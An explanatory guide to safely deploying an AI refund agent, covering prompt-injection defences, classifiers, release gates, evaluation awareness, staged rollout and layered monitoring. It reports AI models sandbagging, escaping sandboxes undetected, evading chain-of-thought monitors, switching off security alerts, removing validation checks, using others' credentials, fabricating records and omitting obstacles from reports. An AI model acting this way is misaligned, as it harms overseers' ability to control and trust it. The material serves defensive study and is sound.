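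For a damaged item, the retailer's program might look up the order, have the quarantined model choose the customer's reason from a fixed list, check the delivery record and send the refund. The quarantined model reads the message and the photo and returns "damaged". The note about the supervisor doesn't change the plan because the program has no step for a supervisor's approval. The note could still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as "damaged" for an intact lamp. The design prevents planted text from adding actions, but other checks have to catch false claims.

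A personal assistant can treat its user's instructions as trusted, but the retailer's customers are strangers who may want money they aren't owed. The plan should therefore come from the retailer's policy, and everything the customer types should go to the quarantined model.

This design is less flexible. A claim for a parcel delivered to a neighbour who has since moved away may not fit any plan, so staff will have to handle it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

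Other defences can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes far more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 60.87% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no defence, 32.02% with a program that detects planted instructions, and 69.91% with the user's request repeated. Such scores warrant some caution because the benchmark has flaws. In one task the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the bill's contents, so even an agent that ignores the planted instruction fails.

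Systems with several agents need the same separation at every handover. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of an instruction planted in a database, which reaches the agent that searches the database and then the agent that requested the search. If the second agent treats the first agent's report as trusted, protecting the first agent achieves little.

### Classifiers on the way in and out

An input classifier can check text before it reaches the model, and an output classifier can check the answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of harmful and acceptable content. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, and the input classifier looks for attempts to get around the output classifier. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and retrain the classifiers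 without changing the main model.

Checking an answer on its own can miss its meaning. "Heat it to 80 degrees for an hour" is harmless in a conversation about yoghurt and possibly dangerous in one about explosives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore uses classifiers that read each answer together with the conversation. To save computing power, one classifier screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second that needs more computation. It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations.

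The complete system costs one-fortieth as much to run as the basic version of the classifier that reads whole exchanges. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which would be five of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests, and some of those refusals would be justified. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a strong result against attacks meant to work on every question, but an attacker may need the answer to only one.

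### Approval for actions nobody can undo

Human approval is most valuable for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or sending money abroad. Requiring it for every action uses up reviewers' attention. If 3,000 of the retailer's daily requests end in a refund and each takes a minute to review, staff need 50 hours a day. If only 60 refunds are large or unusual enough to need approval, staff need one hour and can spend longer on the difficult ones.

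The retailer can also make some actions reversible. If the payment system holds each refund for 30 minutes, staff can cancel a batch of mistaken refunds before any money leaves. The delay is a small inconvenience to customers, and it reduces the number of decisions that have to be right the first time.

OpenAI tested a confirmation policy in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks. The policy tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. With it, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Because some still occurred, there is a good case for building the approval step into the payment system, so that a refund can't go ahead until a staff member confirms it.

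### What two safeguards miss together

Suppose the retailer's checking program misses 5% of wrong refund orders, and the retailer adds a language model that reads the chat and misses 10%. Out of 1,000 wrong orders, the program misses 50. If the language model's mistakes are independent of the program's, it misses 10% of those 50, so the retailer pays five wrong refunds, or 0.5% of the 1,000.

But the orders the program misses may be hard for any checker. If the language model misses half of the 50, the retailer pays 25 wrong refunds, or 2.5%. That is five times as many, yet separate tests of the two safeguards would still show miss rates of 5% and 10%. In the worst case, the language model misses all 50 and adds no protection.

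To find out which case applies, the retailer should test the second safeguard on orders that the first one missed. It would have to plant about 1,000 wrong orders to get 50 that the first safeguard misses. If the language model then misses 25 of those, the retailer can't multiply the two rates.

Using the same model as both agent and checker is the easiest way to create correlated failures. If the agent misreads a blurred delivery date, another copy of the model will probably misread it too, and a forged note that deceives one may deceive the other. A model from a different supplier helps somewhat, but it may have been trained on much of the same web text. A program that compares the claim with the courier's database has different weaknesses, though it relies on the database being right. Human reviewers can also repeat the agent's mistakes if they see only its summary of a chat.

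The order of the checks matters too. If a cheap classifier selects which cases go to an expensive one, the expensive one can't catch anything the cheap one misses. With the same miss rates of 5% and 10%, the cheap classifier misses 50 of 1,000 bad cases and the expensive one misses 95 of the remaining 950. Together they miss 14.5%, more than either would alone. This arrangement saves money, but the cheap classifier needs a low threshold for flagging cases so that it misses very few bad ones.

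### Faults in the software that runs the model

Safeguards can also fail together because they run on the same servers. The software on those servers routes each request to a machine and converts the model's calculations into words. A fault in this software can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The first initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Some users had repeated trouble because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

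The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer.

The third fault had a longer history. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one of the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

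Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would also affect only about eight questions in a test of 1,000. If two of those became wrong answers, the score would fall by 0.2 percentage points, less than it normally varies between runs. Privacy rules protected customers but slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

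Anthropic switched to the exact method of finding the most likely words and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. The retailer depends on its supplier for most of these measures, but it can record the time, model version and software settings for every answer its agent gives. If wrong refusals suddenly double, that record will help staff work out whether the cause is a new returns policy, a new model or a change on servers run by another company.

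## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

The retailer now has a refund agent with limited access, a program that checks the agent's orders and staff who approve the unusual ones. It still has to decide whether to let customers use the system. A release gate is a decision point that a model or system may pass only if specified evidence is available. Without one, a launch tends to go ahead because the date has arrived and nobody has found a reason to stop it.

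### What goes into a release gate

The team should write down its questions and limits before it sees any results, just as it set its risk tolerance before seeing an estimate. For the refund agent, the questions come from the risk register: how many wrong refunds will the retailer pay each day, how many valid claims will the agent refuse, and can a customer open another customer's order?

Repeating a test until the agent passes would make those limits meaningless. If an unsafe version has a 20% chance of passing each run by luck, a team that runs the test up to five times has a 67% chance of getting a pass. The gate should therefore specify how many attempts count, and the team should report every attempt.

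Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, while behaviour tests measure what it does in ordinary work, including when the instructions are unclear or something blocks the task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several behaviour tests for its GPT-6.2 models, including tests of whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial, hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Safeguard tests measure how often the protections catch bad actions planted by testers, and red-teamers look for problems the other testers didn't think of.

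*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of safety frameworks by METR, which measures AI capabilities, finds that developers typically plan to test models during training, before deployment and after it. The frameworks also set conditions for halting if safeguards are inadequate. A check made only before public release comes too late to cover use by the developer's own staff, who may have used the model for months. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

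Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch, and they use different tests. Results for the same model can vary so much that reading only one report would leave someone overconfident. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes an example. On OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. On hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed the model at the frontier, while the testing company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

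What outside evaluators can find also depends on the access they get. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. thezvi welcomes the choice but points out that evaluators get less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them the same. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually can't see real users' conversations, which are often the most informative evidence.

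One named person should decide whether to release the model. At frontier companies, senior leaders usually make the final decision with advice from an internal group. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At the retailer, the operations director could decide after the head of payments and the customer-service manager put any objections in writing.

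The director should also sign a short record of the residual risk. In it, the director might accept up to one wrong refund a day, note that the tests included no holiday traffic, and state that the approval lapses when the supplier changes the model. The supplier will eventually change it, and whoever is in charge then will need to know what the approval depended on.

### Three claims that need different evidence

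A developer may call a model safe because it can't cause a particular harm, because safeguards would prevent that harm, or because the model wouldn't try to cause it. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

To show that a model can't do something, testers have to get its best performance. They should give it good tools and several attempts at each task, and remove its refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability. If skilled testers with plenty of time still can't get the model to do it, most criminals will probably fail too. Testers should reassess the claim when somebody improves the model or builds better tools around it.

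Low scores also mean little if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a model could do this because a person told it to or because it chooses to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged in the biology tests. That is a guess based on scattered results, but a low score from one set of tests is weak evidence when another evaluator finds large gains.

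To show that the safeguards would stop a model, testers should assume it will try to get past them and count how often it succeeds. AISI did this by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitoring program checked the models' actions but had no access to their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out of the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

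If Mythos refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. This figure makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, because it includes runs in which the model refused. The 45% figure, which excludes refusals, is more useful to anyone relying on the safeguard. AISI tested a pre-release version with its own protections switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

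It is hardest to show that a model wouldn't try to do something harmful. Even thousands of good runs can't prove this for situations the testers never created, and one bad run can disprove it. Developers therefore combine behaviour tests with records of real use and a deliberate search for failures. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were delaying their work, and making up records without telling the user.

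In another case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included the monitoring system's notifications and switched off security alerts. It was apparently trying to obey the user, so a test for hostile intentions could easily have missed the problem.

### A safety case for the refund agent

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do so. The paper doesn't apply this to businesses that build products on somebody else's model, but the retailer can write a one-page safety case.

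Its main claim is that the retailer will pay no more than one wrong refund a day, on average, at 10,000 requests a day. The argument has four parts:

1. The agent issues a wrong order on at most 0.1% of requests, because it made no mistakes in 3,000 tests.
2. The checking program stops at least 90% of wrong orders, because it caught all 30 that engineers planted.
3. The test requests resemble what customers will ask, because the team took them from last spring's chats.
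4. Staff will notice if the error rate rises, because they phone 50 customers a week.

The first two parts together keep the retailer within its tolerance, and both are estimates based on measurements. The third part is much weaker, because last spring's customers were talking to human staff and had no Christmas presents to return. If the agent gets 0.3% of requests wrong in December and traffic doubles to 20,000 requests a day, it will issue 60 wrong orders a day. If the planted mistakes were also easier to spot than real ones, and the program catches only 80% of them, the retailer will pay 12 wrong refunds a day.

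The fourth part won't make up for this, because even if the agent makes 12 wrong refunds in 20,000 requests, a random sample of 50 customers a week will rarely include one. The retailer could test the agent on last December's chats, or approve it only until the end of November. Either would be more useful than testing it on another 3,000 requests from the spring.

Frontier developers face the same kind of gap between tests and real work, but with more at stake. A developer that claims its model wouldn't sabotage its research also has to show that the model behaves the same way in both settings, and it may have nothing like last December's chats to check this against.

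OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning are based on the position that a safety case should come before a frontier training run, because agents can do harm while the developer is still training or testing them. The Indian Express quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment, so a developer that follows them completely would still need a separate argument for release.

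Some specialists in safety assurance think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method's discipline, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for rethinking the method's foundations. An older criticism is that people who write a safety case look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. For example, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

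A safety case is still worth writing, because a reader can find the weak step in a written argument and ask for better evidence. But a reader who wants the launch to go ahead probably won't look very hard. The retailer should ask somebody outside the project to write the strongest one-page case against launching, and the operations director should read both cases.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many were asking it for personal advice.

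OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests, which included maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of people using the new version with those of other users. The people using the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. None of the release tests tracked it either, although OpenAI's written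 rules for its models discouraged it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions.

The A/B test couldn't have settled the question, because people often enjoy flattery and may well rate a more sycophantic model higher. The good result that reassured OpenAI could therefore have been caused by the sycophancy. The testers' unease was the main evidence that did not depend on users' approval, but it was vague, and a company can't cancel every launch that makes someone uneasy.

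If testers have a bad feeling about a new version of a model, the developer can turn that feeling into a test. In a day, staff could write 200 messages in which a user describes a poor plan, such as stopping prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and count how often each version approves. If the old version approves 10 of the plans and the new one approves 40, the developer has evidence for the complaint beyond the testers' taste.

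OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. For some launches, it planned an extra trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

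The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had not treated this kind of behaviour as a reason to stop in 2025.

That account rests on press reports, however. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how often the model exceeded its authority, what limit OpenAI applied and whether it set that limit before testing. A company that shelves a model for failing a fixed test has a working release check. If senior managers instead acted because they were nervous after a summer of incidents, they may have made the right decision, but they might not hold the next model to the same standard.

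There is better evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI later released with a system card. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so the similar scores may hide a change in how it behaves outside them.

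### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is now the main threat to evidence from behaviour tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment. The model may notice customer data that looks invented, a tool that contradicts its own earlier output, or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt it. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

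*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. They also mistakenly said this in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

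All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. The models probably did worse because they often misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting planted instructions, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as an attack.

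The researchers tested this explanation experimentally. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose of the evaluation moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose moved the results substantially in the other. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models is a small sample, but the experiment makes it more likely that the models' beliefs about the test affected their behavior.

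A small test of an Anthropic model found a change in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may not conflict with OpenAI's finding, since the extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

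AISI published its own results on December 2, 2026. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it counts only transcripts in which awareness of the test appears to have shaped a substantive choice. An investigator examines the model's internal calculations and a second model scores each transcript, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Three earlier Anthropic models scored between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that the company doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. The criticism is fair, because anyone deciding on a release needs to know what effect the awareness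 had more than how often it had one.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 runs without a failure, but in 96% of them its output mentions that it might be in a test. Only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't mention this. The upper bound on its failure rate from those 120 runs is about 2.5%, compared with 0.1% from all 3,000. Even 2.5% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

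This may make scores too high or too low, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each one. They can make the tests more realistic instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue from there. Agents are harder to test this way because testers also have to simulate their tools, and an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can show the agent that it's being tested.

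Past failures are another good source of tests. OpenAI paused internal use of one model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents, then built new tests from them. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Testers can also run the same case several times, giving the model a different account of the case's purpose each time. If the model behaves consistently, they can trust the result more.

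After release, developers can compare test results with what happens in real use. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its warnings test also tended to respect warnings more in practice. Such a test may help a company choose between two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both. The retailer could use the test to pick a supplier, but shouldn't put the measured failure rate into its refund calculation until staff have checked some real chats.

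A developer that can't trust its behaviour tests may rely more on safeguards such as monitoring, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as a core approach. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. OpenAI also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer therefore needs to test its monitor again before releasing a new model, even if the monitor worked on the last one.

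## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Real customers will do things no tester thought of, so it makes sense for the retailer to give them access to its refund agent gradually. In a staged release, a team gives a new system to a small group, checks the results and widens access only if the results stay within limits it set in advance. If they don't, the team rolls back, which means returning to the previous version or to the people who did the work before.

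### Stages and stop conditions

The retailer could start with its own returns staff. For two weeks, they paste real requests into the agent and read what it proposes, but they decide each claim and pay the refunds themselves. A wrong proposal does no harm as long as the employee notices it, and the team can compare each proposal with the employee's decision. After that, the agent takes 1% of customer chats, then 10%, then all of them.

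A program should pick the customers at random, because staff picking by hand may choose the easy chats. Each customer should stay in the same group. Otherwise, someone the agent wrongly refused could open new chats until one reached a human, and the team might never hear about the refusal.

Before each stage, the team writes down how long it will last, what will end it early and who can make that decision. Some failures should end a stage the first time they happen, such as the agent showing a customer someone else's address. Wrong refunds need a more careful rule. The retailer tolerates one in 10,000 requests, or one a day at full traffic, so even an acceptable agent may pay one during a trial.

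### What a small stage can miss

At 1% of traffic, the agent handles 100 requests a day. If it pays a wrong refund on 0.1% of requests, ten times the retailer's limit, the chance of a week without a wrong refund is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. A team that widens the release after one such week would approve an agent this bad about half the time.

A longer or larger trial gives a more reliable result. The table shows how often different rules would stop an agent just within the limit and one ten times over it.

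| Trial | Stop at | Chance of stopping an agent at the limit (0.01% wrong) | Chance of stopping an agent at ten times the limit (0.1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for 7 days (700 requests) | First wrong refund | 7% | 50% |
| 1% for 30 days (3,000 requests) | First wrong refund | 26% | 95% |
| 1% for 30 days (3,000 requests) | Second wrong refund | 4% | 80% |
| 10% for 10 days (10,000 requests) | Fourth wrong refund | 2% | 99% |

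The trial at 10% is the best at telling the two agents apart, and it is cheap. The worse agent would pay its fourth wrong refund after about four days, by which time the retailer would have lost about $480. A team whose system could kill someone can't let errors happen in order to learn from them, so it has to learn more from tests and staff use before running a trial like this.

These figures assume that staff find every wrong refund. At 100 requests a day, they can read every chat in under two hours. At 1,000, they may have time only for the 300 or so that end in a refund, and would need to check a sample of the rest to find wrongful refusals.

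Some failures won't appear at 1% of traffic, however long the team waits. The payment system may confirm slowly only when it is busy, so double refunds might start once the agent handles thousands of requests. Fraud can also grow with access, because people have little reason to share a trick that works on the agent while 99% of customers can't reach it. The team should therefore read chats closely after each increase, even if the previous stage went well.

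### Rolling back

The retailer can return to human staff only if it still has them. If one trained employee handles 80 requests a day, replacing the agent takes 125 people, and a year after launch most of the former staff will have other jobs. The retailer therefore needs smaller steps it can take immediately. It could switch off the refund tool and let the agent answer questions, or go back to last month's version of the agent.

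A saved version has to include everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, such as its instructions, the policy text, its permissions and the checking program's settings. If engineers restore only the model, they may leave the fault in place. They should practise a rollback before launch and time it. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, which is a long time if an agent is paying out money. A rollback doesn't recover refunds or recall emails, so staff need a list of the affected customers.

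Rolling back gives a team time to find the cause, but the team may only block the symptom. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of its model for long tasks, but argues that the underlying fault was the model's willingness to get around restrictions to finish its task. On this view, a company that keeps patching individual escapes will have more trouble later. Before relaunching, the team should have evidence both that the model's behaviour has changed and that the new barrier works.

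### What to watch after release

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six areas. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

| Area | What the retailer could track | A problem that Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
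| Function: does it still work as intended? | Wrong refunds in a sample that staff check | Teams often have no reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operation: is the service steady? | How long the payment system takes to confirm | Logs sit on many separate systems |
| Human factors: how do people and the system affect each other? | Customers who give up after a refusal | Surveys mostly attract unhappy people |
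| Security: can people attack or misuse it? | Planted instructions in photos and messages | A model may behave differently when it knows it has a monitor |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Card numbers left in stored chats | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of service |
| Wider effects: what does it do to people at large? | Refusal rates by region and language | Thousands of people may share a harm that no single case reveals |

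Rao and colleagues identified these problems through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They recorded what practitioners said but did not measure how common each problem is. Their review stopped in June 2025, so some gaps may have narrowed since then. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to the subject.

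Participants wanted guidance on what to measure and what to do when a measurement looks wrong. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The retailer addresses this by naming an owner for each hazard in its risk register. Responsibility is harder to assign for AI tools that employees use through personal accounts. If a supervisor pastes a difficult claim into a private chatbot and follows its advice, the retailer's logs will show only a human decision.

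Even a single refund can be hard to investigate when its logs are scattered. The retailer may hold the chat, its bank the payment and the courier the delivery record. If all three include the same reference number, an investigator can match them in minutes. The logs also need protection against editing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents accidental changes and stops an agent from altering the record to hide what it did.

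Complete logs create a privacy risk because they contain whatever customers typed. The retailer could scan every chat with a program and let staff read only the flagged chats and a random sample.

How often to monitor a system depends partly on how quickly the harm grows. A payment fault can cost thousands of dollars in an hour, so a program should check every refund as it happens. A difference in refusal rates between two regions takes weeks of data to establish, so hourly checks would produce mostly noise.

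### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in what a system receives or in how well it performs. If the retailer starts selling furniture, customers will ask who collects an unwanted sofa, and the agent may have no procedure for that. The agent can also change how customers behave. Once people learn that "damaged" gets a refund faster than "changed my mind", more of them will write "damaged".

To notice drift, the team needs a baseline from the first weeks of use. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 daily requests end in a refund. If the count varied only by chance, it would be within about 90 of 3,000 on 95% of days. A day with 3,300 refunds therefore needs an explanation, though the cause may be a sale or a regular Monday increase.

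Ten extra wrong refunds would not be noticeable in that total. The team can find them only by checking individual refunds, and the correct answer may arrive late. For example, a courier might take three weeks to establish that a "missing" parcel reached the customer. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that correct answers are often delayed, expensive or impossible to get after deployment.

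### Changes by suppliers

The agent's behaviour may also change unexpectedly because the supplier has updated the model. To detect this, the retailer can run the same 500 saved requests every night and compare the answers with known correct ones. If the agent usually gets five wrong and one night gets 20 wrong, the supplier has probably changed the model or its servers. If the nightly score is steady but refunds are rising, the cause is more likely to be a change in the customers, the products or the retailer's own policy.

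The contract should require notice of changes and let the retailer keep using, for a while, the version it tested. Even 30 days' notice is short, because a 30-day trial at 1% of traffic would leave no time to fix a fault. A ten-day trial at 10% would leave 20 days.

Workshop participants described trouble keeping up with rapid releases and checking that new features complied with policy before anyone used them. A retailer can avoid some of this trouble by requiring that new features arrive switched off. For example, if a new feature lets the agent remember customers between chats, an old forged note could affect a new claim, which the original tests would not have covered.

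### Retirement

At some point, supervising the agent will cost more than the agent saves, or the supplier will withdraw the model. Rao and colleagues list two related open questions: when an organisation should stop re-evaluating a model, and whether withdrawing the model is reason enough to stop.

When the retailer shuts the agent down, it should first stop sending it new chats and pass open claims to staff, then watch for a month to see whether anything still contacts the agent. For example, a warehouse program may have been requesting return labels from it without customer service knowing. Engineers can cancel the agent's keys and close its accounts only after the traffic has stopped. The retailer should delete the chats it doesn't need but keep the records it needs for disputes, since a customer may challenge a refusal months later.

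### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitoring program examines 10,000 of the agent's actions, of which 10 are bad. It catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises nine real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff spend about nine hours finding nine bad actions.

Catching every bad action would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, removing about 90 false alarms, but a monitor that flags less usually misses more bad actions too. The share of alarms that are false also grows as the agent improves. If one action in 10,000 were bad, the same monitor would raise about 101 alarms, at most one of them real. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

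Teams add review stages to escape this trade-off. The retailer could set a cheap program to catch 99% of bad actions, even if it wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The program would pass on about 509 cases. A slower and more expensive reviewer, probably another AI model, might then catch 95% of the bad actions among them and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. Staff would receive about 19 alarms, about nine of them real. They would find as many bad actions as before with less than a fifth of the alarms, provided that the second reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

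Having people review cases in the middle of this process can create a bottleneck. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. It is usually better for people to review only the few cases that remain at the end, with enough evidence and time to decide.

### OpenAI's stages and layers of review

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring between August and November 2026, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The company has published an unusual amount about the new system, but the figures below come from OpenAI unless another source is cited.

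OpenAI divides the use of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of isolation.

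In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI depends more at this stage on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get past restrictions. Similarly, a retailer can tolerate bad proposals from a refund agent while staff pay the refunds, but once the agent can pay, its reliability and the payment limits matter much more.

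OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out four layers of review. According to NDTV Profit, the first layer uses probes that read the model's internal activity and are designed to flag too much. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.

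For sensitive work, the last layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records, because the transcript alone may not show everything the agent's code did. It then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. If a new type of fraud got past the retailer's first check 20 times a day, a 5% sample would contain about one case a day, which the second check could catch. The most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the company's internal coding traffic, where a missed case could do the most damage, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer for a fuller check.

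OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For a retailer that spends $1,000 a day on its agent, a similar increase would be about $200 a day, which is less than the cost of two wrong refunds.

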